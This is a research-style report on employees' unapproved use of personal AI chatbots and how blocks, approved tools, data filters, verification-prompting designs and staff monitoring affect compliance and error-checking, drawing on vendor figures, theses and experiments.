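Netskope sells software that inspects employees' internet traffic. The software can detect whether someone has signed in to a chatbot with a personal account or a company-managed one, and Netskope publishes totals across its customers. The table shows the share of AI users with each kind of account, from Netskope's 2026 worldwide and European reports.

| Account used for AI | Worldwide, October 2024 to October 2025 | Europe, March 2025 to March 2026 |
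|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% to 47% | 79% to 43% |
| Managed by the company | 25% to 62% | 28% to 72% |
| Both (also counted in the rows above) | 4% to 9% | 7% to 15% |

Netskope calls the shift encouraging, and it does suggest that companies have been issuing AI accounts quickly. But it doesn't show that many employees gave up their personal accounts. In the worldwide data, the number of people using AI apps in the average organisation tripled over the same year. At Netskope's percentages, a company that grew from 100 AI users to 300 would have gone from 78 people using personal accounts to 141, and all of the original 78 could still be among them.

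In Netskope's European data, AI users grew from 35% to 65% of all people. The share of everyone using a personal AI account was therefore about 28% both at the start (79% of 35%) and at the end (43% of 65%), while the share using a company account rose from about 10% to 47%. These estimates are rough because Netskope's figures are averages across organisations. Still, they are what one would expect if company accounts went mostly to new AI users, and if some existing users added one without giving up their personal accounts.

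The company accounts may still have prevented a lot of personal account use. Without them, the newcomers might have signed up for personal accounts at the old rate, and about half of everyone would have been using one. But the newcomers may instead have been cautious people who wouldn't have used AI at work without a company account. Testing this would require comparing them with similar staff whose employer hadn't issued accounts yet.

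Some of the fall in personal account use could come from restrictions rather than better tools. Over the same period, the share of organisations with real-time controls on data going to personal cloud apps rose from 70% to 77%, according to Netskope's worldwide report.

Netskope also can't monitor what an employee does on her own phone over a mobile network. If the analyst's firm blocked her personal chatbot and she switched to using it on her phone, Netskope's data would look the same as if she had stopped. The more employees switched to their phones, the more the data would overstate how much the block reduced chatbot use.

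Netskope has a commercial interest in showing both that shadow AI is still a serious problem and that controls like its own work. Its customers are also unusual because they have already paid for such controls. But Akamai, another security company, has a similar estimate. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), written for Akamai, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts, though this counts conversations, not people.

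### The 89% reduction and other advertised results

Some security writers claim that unauthorised AI use falls by 89% when employers provide approved tools. *Shadow AI explained*, by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat detection, attributes the figure to the publication Healthcare Brew and describes it as the result of one intervention at one healthcare system. Later, the article presents it as a result for "healthcare organizations" in general. Del Águila's *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal* instead credits the 89% to Microsoft research published at RSAC 2026, a security conference, and concludes that nearly all shadow AI fills a gap left by the employer.

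Both attributions could be right if, for example, Microsoft was describing a hospital customer. But neither Vectra AI nor del Águila explains whose use fell, how the drop was measured, or over what period, so the figure is too poorly documented to use in a business case.

A second claim in Vectra AI's article has a similar problem. Its summary says that nearly half of employees continue using personal AI accounts after a ban, while the main text says that nearly half *would* continue. The main text's wording suggests a survey question about a hypothetical ban, and people may be more willing to say they would defy a ban than to do it when their job is at stake.

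Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* gives the numbers behind its percentage. Aona, which sells a browser extension that controls AI use, counted 446 prompts that staff at one anonymous client had sent outside the approved tool. The client then blocked unwanted platforms and added guardrails that act before a prompt is sent. Thirty days later, the count was 32.

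This is a before-and-after comparison at a single organisation, chosen by the company that sold it the software. The organisation also guided staff to Microsoft Copilot, so it's unclear whether the block, the guardrails or the approved tool caused the drop. A browser extension would also miss prompts that staff typed on their own phones. The drop is large enough that the measures probably changed what staff did in the browser, at least for a month.

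### What a block can achieve

In Netskope's worldwide data, 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. At the average organisation, staff have tried to use 10 AI apps and were blocked. The most commonly blocked apps are ZeroGPT, which checks whether text is AI-written (blocked by 45% of organisations), and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (43%).

Netskope concludes that blocks "have generally been very effective". Its evidence is that the number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average number in use at an organisation rose only from 6 to 8. But a company without blocks might also have ignored most of the new apps, because few people need more than two or three chatbots. The number of apps is also a poor measure of violations, because everyone in an office could paste client data into the same personal chatbot and it would count as only one app.

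These examples suggest that a block is likely to work when employees can do their jobs without the blocked tool. The analyst doesn't need ZeroGPT to finish her report, so she has little reason to get around the block. The same is true of DeepSeek if her firm has given her an equally good chatbot. Blocking the only tool that can do the job is much riskier, because she still has to get the job done.

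Samsung is a popular example of a ban that supposedly failed. According to Vectra AI, three of its semiconductor engineers pasted source code, meeting transcripts and chip test sequences into ChatGPT within a month in 2023. Samsung banned the tool, then reversed its decision and began developing its own AI system. Vectra AI concludes that "reactive bans fail".

The reversal suggests that Samsung did not want its staff to go without AI for long, but it doesn't show whether they obeyed the ban. A company might well drop a ban that kept its data safe because the lost productivity cost too much. JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT and then, in August 2024, announced its own interface for AI models, as IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI* describes. Both restrictions may have been sensible temporary measures, but the longer a restriction lasts, the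 more time staff have to find a way around it and get used to it.

### Why staff with Copilot still use other tools

Providing an approved tool doesn't end shadow AI either. For *AI in the Shadows*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Bergh, Hörnfeldt and Schnitzer (2026) interviewed 14 people at seven organisations in Sweden. All seven organisations had Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, but interviewees at every one could explain why colleagues might use other AI tools. Most interviewees helped govern AI, so they were largely giving their opinion of other people's motives.

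Many thought other tools were better at particular jobs, such as Claude for writing code and making presentations, and Gemini for images. One had heard from many people that Copilot was much worse than ChatGPT. Others thought the real problem was that staff wrote poor instructions. An employer can test this by giving the approved tool and the one staff prefer the same task and instructions. If the approved tool does as well, staff need some practice with it. If it does worse, their complaint is justified, and a campaign telling them to use it will probably annoy them.

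Habit was another explanation. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home has a bookmark for it and clicks on it at work without thinking. They may have no excuse in mind and no objection to Copilot. Some employees with a Copilot licence had never opened it. A block should work unusually well on people acting out of habit, particularly if the blocked page links to the approved tool, because they have no strong reason to use ChatGPT on their phones instead.

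People who know the rules well don't always follow them. One senior interviewee, who worked on AI governance, admitted to using paid versions of ChatGPT and Claude on a private laptop and using some of the results at work. A network filter on company computers would not detect the use of those tools on a private laptop.

The way organisations approved tools caused several problems. At one organisation, the approval process for a new use of AI took three to six months or longer, although an employee could build an AI agent in an hour. The organisation was working on a faster route for low-risk uses. An interviewee elsewhere said that people ignore such a process when it becomes too inconvenient. Approval also has to keep up with a changing market. Another interviewee said that a different company takes the lead every quarter. An employer can't buy every new leading tool, but it could answer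 requests within days and explain its refusals.

Company rules were sometimes unclear or contradictory. At a consulting company, one leader would tell staff they could use a tool and another would forbid it. Some employees assumed the company had approved a tool because it was shown at an inspiration session run by a partner. The company's draft policy allowed only approved AI tools, but the list of approved tools was unfinished. Staff could truthfully say they didn't know what was allowed, and providing a better chatbot would not have changed that.

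*Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Semionovas, 2026), a master's thesis from Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, supports this last point with ten interviews at six organisations. Semionovas also spoke to employees who use AI but don't manage it. Managers often said that policies and approval processes were in place, while employees found the same rules unclear, hard to find or remote from their daily work. A firm that asks only its managers may therefore miss these problems.

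Bergh and colleagues conclude that an organisation's strictness doesn't determine how much shadow AI it has, and that restrictions risk leading employees to hide it. Both claims may be true, but the interviews can't establish either, because nobody counted and compared unapproved use at the seven organisations. One interviewee thought his employer's open approach had led to less shadow AI, but added that he might have to take that back in a year.

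The largest case of unauthorised use in the thesis was at a company that checked its traffic and found about 10,000 employees using ChatGPT. It responded by buying a company licence for ChatGPT and blocking about 200 other AI tools. The interviewee admitted that the block list was imperfect because new tools appeared every day. But employees who were blocked from another tool could now use ChatGPT instead, which makes the combination more promising than either measure alone.

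### Stopping the data instead of the tool

Some of the Swedish organisations worried less about which chatbot employees used than about what information they entered. One let staff try other AI services to learn from them, and concentrated on protecting its information. Another graded its information from C1 (public) to C4 (top management only) and allowed only C1 information in outside AI services.

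A grade on a document is only a written rule until software enforces it. The second organisation was building a filter to inspect data before it left the company. The filter would probably either delete any personal data it found in a prompt or warn the employee. Only deletion passes the design-change test. A warning should still help people who made an honest mistake, but the analyst already knows whose data it is, so she may click past the warning.

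A warning is more useful if it offers a way to finish the task. An analyst can comply with one click if the warning reads, "This text contains customer names. Open it in the approved tool?" If she has to close the window, find another program and start again, complying slows her down when she has the least time.

If a company filters data instead of blocking a whole tool, the analyst can still ask her favourite chatbot how to word an email, so she has less reason to move everything to her phone. But the filter has to recognise what is confidential. It can find account numbers by their regular format, but it may miss a client's plan to close a factory if the plan is written as an ordinary sentence with no names in it. The analyst could also disguise the names herself, which might protect the client or might only get the text past the filter.

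Half of the organisations in Netskope's worldwide data use filters of this kind for AI, compared with 63% for personal cloud apps. Detected data violations doubled over the year, to an average of 223 a month per organisation, while the number of prompts grew sixfold. Violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds. People may have become more careful, or they may have used AI for more harmless tasks. Netskope suspects that many violations went unnoticed, because the other half of its customers have no enforceable data rules for AI.

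An employer can also make an unapproved tool less attractive without banning it. The consulting company with the unfinished list was introducing a system that raises a computer's risk score if it finds an unapproved coding tool. Above a certain score, the employee has to keep proving her identity to reach company data. A third organisation didn't pursue the few developers who used their own AI tools, because it expected them to tire of paying for licences and usage once the approved tools were good enough. Both approaches depend on the approved tool being less trouble than the alternative, so they make sense only after the employer has supplied one that works.

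## Which workflow changes make people check AI output?

The analyst can use an approved AI tool and still send a summary without checking its figures against the client's file. Checking takes time, and on most days she would find nothing wrong.

A self-interested worker checks AI output when p × L is greater than c, where p is her estimate of the chance of an error, L is the loss she would bear if an error got through, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the summary contains a wrong figure. If the client found it, she would spend four hours correcting the report and apologising. By skipping the check, she would therefore lose an average of 12 minutes (5% of 240). The check takes 20 minutes, so she skips it.

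If a wrong figure wastes 40 hours in total for everyone involved, skipping the check wastes two hours on average, so the firm would want the analyst to spend 20 minutes checking. She skips the check because she bears only a tenth of the loss.

| Term | Controls that can change it |
|---|---|
| p, the perceived chance of an error | Highlighted passages, uncertainty marks, figures on how often the tool is wrong |
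| L, the worker's own loss | Individual feedback, a reviewer who traces errors to their source |
| c, the cost of checking | Links from each figure to its source, time reserved for checking, fewer things to check |

If links cut the check to 8 minutes, the analyst would do it even if nothing else changed. She would also do it if she learned that the tool gets a figure wrong in one summary in ten, because she would then lose an average of 24 minutes by skipping it. Excuses fit the rule too, because her loss, L, includes the guilt she would feel, and telling herself "it's only a summary" makes L smaller.

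Some experiments on these controls measure whether people checked the AI's output, some whether they caught errors, and some whether the finished work was better. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A person can open every source and still miss a wrong figure, or catch the AI's errors but also reject some of its good advice.

### Where the rule holds and where it fails

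*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) used mazes to test how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI. In the first study, 340 people had to pick the right exit from four, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. People accepted wrong suggestions more often when the maze was larger and therefore harder to check. Drawing the AI's route on the maze led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes but made no detectable difference on the smaller ones.

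The drawn route helped because people could check it without solving the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route visibly went through a wall. A link from a figure to its row in the client's file similarly makes the figure easy to check, whereas an analyst given a fluent paragraph explaining the figure would still have to find the row herself.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this reasoning to how long a person should check. In one example, a defect takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's drafts are wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, which saves time but leaves the share of finished work that is defective unchanged. Faster checking does reduce that share.

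The model also shows why trusting an AI too much can look productive. If an AI errs in 10% of drafts and the worker believes it errs in 1%, she saves about 12 minutes per task, but the total loss is about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra defects. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer skipped seven more of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. Afterwards, 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure, compared with none under the true rate. The result illustrates the model, but it is weak evidence about staff.

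The rule fails for automation bias because people can't weigh a choice they don't notice. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid responded far less reliably than those who had only the flight instruments. Reading an instrument takes seconds, so the effort of checking probably doesn't explain the difference. A larger penalty might not have helped unless something had also prompted the students to look.

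### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts people when they would otherwise accept the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

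Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

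Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people caught. But it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by seeing wrong advice, and it did not detectably improve their answers overall. People in the forcing groups probably also rejected a little more good advice, which would cancel out the gain.

If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a good one, as with a drug dose, catching more errors may justify forcing even if the average score stays the same. Forcing would just be a nuisance when choosing between two wordings of an email.

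Answering before seeing the AI's output also suits decisions better than drafts. A manager can easily record a view on whether to approve an expense claim before seeing the AI's. The analyst would have to summarise the client's file herself, which is the work she wanted help with. She could instead take a minute to write down roughly what she expects the main figures to be, which might make a wildly wrong one stand out.

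*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans, and the drafts repeated them. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some did both. The rest only clicked a "Proceed" button.

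In the raw results, no prompt was reliably better than the button at helping people tell whether a draft contained an error. People who looked for assumptions did best and those who imagined a failure did worst, with the button group in between. Statistical adjustment reversed the order of all four groups, and also reversed which tasks people judged most accurately. This may have happened because someone coded right answers as wrong in one of the analyses. Until the researchers resolve this, employers have no good reason to adopt these prompts or to rule them out.

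### Highlighting likely errors

A test at the consulting firm Accenture comes closest to the analyst's job. According to Fortune (2024), 140 of the firm's research professionals took part. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three randomly assigned versions of the draft. One had no highlighting, another marked possible errors and listed information the draft had left out, and the third also marked passages that were probably correct.

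People with the unmarked draft missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second. The difference was larger for omissions. People with the unmarked draft noticed 17% of them, compared with 54% for people whose draft marked only errors and omissions and 48% for those with all the markings. Marking everything increased the time taken by 43% in one task and 61% in the other. Marking only errors and omissions had no statistically significant effect on time, but the groups were small, so it may still have slowed people somewhat.

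These are good results from professionals doing realistic work, and they suggest that tools should mark likely problems without also marking what is probably fine. Their main weakness is that the researchers used human judgement as well as algorithms to produce the highlighting, so someone had already done part of the checking. No such tool existed, and a real one would miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

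Marking passages might lead people to read only those. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report how many of these errors participants caught or rate the summaries' overall quality. The final texts were still 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's, so participants seem to have corrected the draft without rethinking it much.

People also misjudged whether the tool had helped them. Those with highlighting were no more likely than those without it to say they had become aware of which errors to look for. Gosline, who led the research at MIT, concludes in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that employers should "beware of individual-level solutions for structural problems". Asking staff which checks they find useful would therefore be a poor way to choose which checks to use.

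Highlighting can also speed up checking without making it accurate. In *HoT* (2025), the AI marked the facts in a question that supported each part of its answer. Sixty-three students judged whether such answers were right, and the marks cut their time by nearly 25%. With the marks, they recognised 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A manager who measured only the time saved would miss the errors that people failed to catch.

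### Source links and uncertainty marks

Links to sources make checking easier, but people usually don't click them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every AI system tested. They clicked less often than they hovered, and even with ChatGPT they clicked only about 12% of the time. People were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate.

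Links can still help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong | Minutes spent when the AI was wrong |
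|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 1.39 |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 1.44 |

Links made people more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. Averaged over both kinds of question, accuracy rose from about 45% with neither links nor explanations to 53% with links alone. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Explanations would look better with an AI that is right much more often than this one, so a firm needs to know roughly how often its own tool errs before choosing between links and explanations.

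More than half of the participants (189) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one for every answer that included links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the clickers may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave the wrong answer more often than not in these cases, so a record showing that the analyst opened a source would not prove that she had noticed a mistake. Kim and colleagues also used working, mostly accurate links, which real AI tools don't always provide.

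With a link to a long document, the analyst still has to search for the figure she wants to check. She would probably check more if clicking on a figure opened the client's spreadsheet at the right cell and showed the number there beside her own. The maze experiment suggests that this would help most with large files, where she would otherwise have to search for the cell.

Uncertainty marks are meant to direct people to the doubtful parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested them on 192 people answering medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no marks.

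Scores for each step made people check less. People who saw them clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks, and also searched the web less. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI slightly more often. The groups did not differ detectably in time or in accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

People may have consulted the marks instead of the sources. The marks may not have been reliable enough for that, because AI models often assign too much confidence to wrong answers and the researchers had not selected the marks for quality. Accuracy ratings helped the AI-trained doctors in the trial described earlier, perhaps because they knew enough medicine to act on a warning. An employer should test its tool's marks against known errors before showing them to staff, because staff will probably check wrong figures least if the tool marks them as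 certain.

### Time pressure

If the analyst has only half an hour and a full check takes longer, she can't do one, however much she fears an error. Source links might make the check short enough to fit, and a later deadline would give her more time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They limited the experts' time for half of the images. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

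Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it increased the experts' reliance on the AI and the size of their errors when they followed bad advice. With 28 participants and few reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others.

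Deadlines can also affect which design works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues compared showing the AI's advice immediately with showing it after people gave their own answer. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when they saw the advice immediately. Those who answered first also became marginally more likely to follow wrong advice when hurried, although this may have depended on how the researchers divided the time between the two stages. A firm that asks employees to answer first without giving them extra time may therefore lose some of the benefit.

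Evidence from actual project work is thinner. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes teams that produced material with AI faster than they could evaluate it together. One team complained of "no time to consume AI generated results". Another decided about half an hour in not to use AI to design its experiment, where a mistake would have been impossible to undo. The teams didn't record what they did with 27 of 33 logged AI outputs, though they may have checked them. The sprint had no comparison group with more time, so it can't show that the deadline caused the problem.

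Estimating tumour cells from an image is also very different from checking a consultant's report. A firm could test the effect of deadlines on its own work by giving randomly chosen teams an extra half hour for AI-assisted summaries and counting the errors that remain. It should tell the teams that the extra time is for checking, or they may spend it on layout.

### Accountability and second reviewers

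Making people answer for their work should raise L, but the evidence that this makes them check automated advice is mixed. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights, accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect, while whether the pilots themselves felt accountable for their performance did matter.

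That last finding is a correlation, so it may only show that careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots are also used to answering for mistakes, so the researchers' instructions may have added little. Telling the analyst that she is "responsible for all AI output" may likewise add little if her name is already on the report. She might pay more attention to a colleague who shows her two wrong figures from her summary the next day.

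Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because each reviewer may relax when the other is there. Moral disengagement theory predicts this effect, which psychologists call social loafing. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they should catch 96%, but social loafing could lower that figure.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. When people with a partner expected only the team's performance to count, they made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and the pair caught more failures than one person.

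A machine can have an effect similar to a partner's. In an experiment by Cymek and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Students working with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). This was a small study of students, but the analyst would be in much the same position if she knew that software had already screened her summary.

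Individual feedback is therefore an important part of a four-eyes rule, which requires two people to review the work. The firm could have the second reviewer check a fixed sample of figures, record what each person missed, and tell them both. Two signatures on the report would not be enough, because each signer could assume that the other had checked it. The second reviewer also needs time for the review, or both people will have an excuse for skipping it.

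### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests for approval lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved nearly all permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid more than a thousand testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous one. The great majority approved it, and testers who had already seen many requests were the least likely to catch it.

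Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which makes L unusually small. Programmers protecting their own code might do better. Still, these results measure whether people caught a planted danger, which is much better evidence than an approval rate.

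The same users rejected a substantial minority of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Plans are better to review than single commands because there are fewer of them and each one matters more. People may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rejection rates isn't a direct measure of how well users detect danger.

A "Have you checked this?" box after every AI answer would probably become routine for the analyst within weeks. A single check before the report goes to the client could be more thorough. If the summary contains 40 figures and three of them determine the price she recommends, the report template could require her to open the sources of those three and of two others chosen at random. At a minute each, that takes five minutes instead of the 40 needed to check every figure. Because any of the other figures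 could be chosen, she has a reason to be careful with them too.

The firm may eventually want to drop the check for routine summaries, and Lijo calculates how much evidence that would take. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same type and find no errors. Twenty clean summaries would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 14%.

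## Does monitoring staff reduce violations, and what does it cost?

A report template can make the analyst open a source, but it can't show whether she read it or affect what she pastes into her personal chatbot. To learn either, an employer has to monitor her or her work.

Monitoring usually reduces the conduct it measures, at least while the monitoring lasts, according to studies that recorded what people did in call centres, restaurants and hospitals. None of these studies involved AI, and other research found that monitored employees broke more rules because they felt less responsible for their actions. For unchecked AI output, the safest option is to audit samples of finished work, which is less intrusive than watching staff and less likely to lead to the wrong person being accused.

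### How monitoring could work

Monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, and it can also remove the excuse that nobody minds. If no manager has ever asked about personal chatbots, the analyst can easily believe that the firm doesn't care about them. A polite question about last Thursday's upload would make that hard to believe. However, if staff know about a log but nobody reads it, the log could strengthen the excuse, because she can tell herself the IT department must have seen the upload and didn't object.

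Employers can monitor staff in several ways. They can log activity, such as uploads to chatbots, for someone to consult later. In a random audit, the firm closely examines a small sample of work, such as a few of an analyst's reports, and she doesn't know in advance which ones it will pick.

A live alert notifies the employee or a manager of a possible violation as it happens. It may prevent harm, but every mistaken alert interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. Team-level feedback gives a department its monthly total of violations without naming anyone. It is the least intrusive of these methods, but each person can assume that the others are the problem, and people may check less, as they did in Cymek's experiments.

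### Audits in call centres and software in restaurants

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the likely cost. In a field experiment, they varied how closely an employer monitored its call centre staff, some of whom were reporting made-up donations. A significant fraction of the employees behaved like rational cheaters.

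The researchers set the level of monitoring themselves, so managers watching dishonest staff more closely can't explain the result. But a higher audit risk reduced false reports only among some workers. Honest employees have nothing to change, and habitual cheats may not think about the risk. Audits of AI use would probably also affect only some of the staff who break the rules.

A much larger study, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), examined 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that checks sales records for theft. In the most common trick, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink to another customer's bill and keeps the money. The software sent managers a weekly report naming waiters whose records suggested theft.

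The vendor ran the same software on sales records from before each installation, so the researchers could measure earlier thefts that managers had never heard about. Restaurants got the software at different times, depending mainly on the vendor's installation schedule, so the researchers could also compare restaurants that had it with others still waiting for it.

Detectable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. This percentage reduction is more than twice that from the phishing training at UC San Diego Health. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, though some restaurants had used the software for less than three months when the study ended. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but most of the improvement came from people who stayed and changed their behaviour.

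Few managers fired anyone. Many had been waiters themselves and weren't surprised by the thefts, and replacing everyone on the list would have been expensive. Most managers seem to have told staff about the software, either in an announcement or casually. So the fall in theft didn't require harsh punishment, although the waiters may have expected it.

Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, far more than the detected theft. This suggests that waiters didn't mainly respond by switching to kinds of theft outside the six that the software counted, though some may have. Either they sold more to make up for lost income, or the software also stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't identify. Pierce and colleagues think the increase in sales probably depended on tips, which gave waiters an honest way to earn more. A salaried analyst who stops using her chatbot has no similar way to earn more,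 and her work may take longer.

### Hand washing, and what happened when monitoring stopped

Like checking AI output, washing hands before entering a patient's room takes a little time, must be done repeatedly, and can usually be skipped without visible consequence. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) studied 71 units at 42 hospitals that gave staff electronic badges to record whether they used the sanitiser dispensers. Their paper, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, covered more than 20 million occasions for hand cleaning over three and a half years.

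Hand-washing compliance among hospital workers with RFID badges rose from about 40% to about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that hand washing did not change among workers without a badge, so a general hygiene campaign is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The data came from the company that sells the badges, but the researchers did the analysis.

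The improvement continued until month 20 and then slowly reversed. After three years, dispenser use had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above its level before monitoring began. Units that already had better compliance gained more from the badges. This suggests that an employer should establish a workable rule that most staff follow before monitoring the exceptions.

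Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and their compliance fell below its level before the badges were introduced. Those units still counted each dispenser's total use, but that evidently didn't prevent the decline. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 dispenser uses per bed per day to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting point for the whole study, so one of these numbers may be wrong.

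Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suspects that monitoring had "crowded out" the staff's own motivation, so that little remained once the badges were gone. She adds in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the data can't test this. The researchers also did not choose which units stopped monitoring. A hospital that stopped may have lost interest in hand hygiene more generally, and its staff may have been responding to that instead.

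Even so, a firm that audits AI summaries for three months and then stops could end up with less checking than it had before. Human auditors may have an even briefer effect. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring and found that the auditors' influence on hand hygiene did not last long.

Monitoring in short, repeated periods might help. *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance*, from Becker's ASC, describes a hospital system that ran for three four-week periods at six-month intervals. Staff participation rose at the start of each period and then declined. A firm could audit AI-assisted work for a few weeks at irregular intervals, but it would also need to sample work between audits to learn whether people checked it only when they expected an audit.

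### When monitoring supplies the excuse

By contrast, *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) found across two studies that monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly, according to the summary on downes.ca. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of agency, meaning that employees felt less responsible for their own conduct.

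Thiel told BRINK News that monitoring and misconduct were strongly correlated. That might only be because employers monitor staff they already distrust, but the proposed explanation is plausible, and it implies that monitoring gives staff an excuse. If software inspects everything the analyst sends, she can tell herself that catching client data is the software's job. Her employer's monitoring makes this denial of responsibility more believable.

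Monitoring can also make employees feel entitled to do less. In Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), Thiel imagines a worker who concludes that the employer neither trusts nor values them, "so why should I do good work?" He says most people in his research reacted badly to monitoring, especially when employers used it to punish. He adds that some may welcome it for catching colleagues who don't do their share.

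The researchers found that employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of agency, according to the copy of their article published by EQ Consultants. Advisory Board (2022) reports that the researchers also advise employers to explain what data they will collect and how they will use it, and to present monitoring as help rather than punishment. The fairness finding is better evidence than this advice, because employees may feel no better treated when their employer describes the same software in friendlier terms.

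These results may be consistent with the restaurant study, because monitoring can reduce the act it detects and still make people less careful about everything else. The restaurants showed little sign of this side effect, since sales and tips both rose. But their managers rarely confronted anyone, and their staff earned more by working harder. An office that sends the analyst a reprimand after every alert would offer neither advantage. To find out whether its monitoring backfires, an employer would have to measure something the software doesn't cover, such as errors in reports written without AI.

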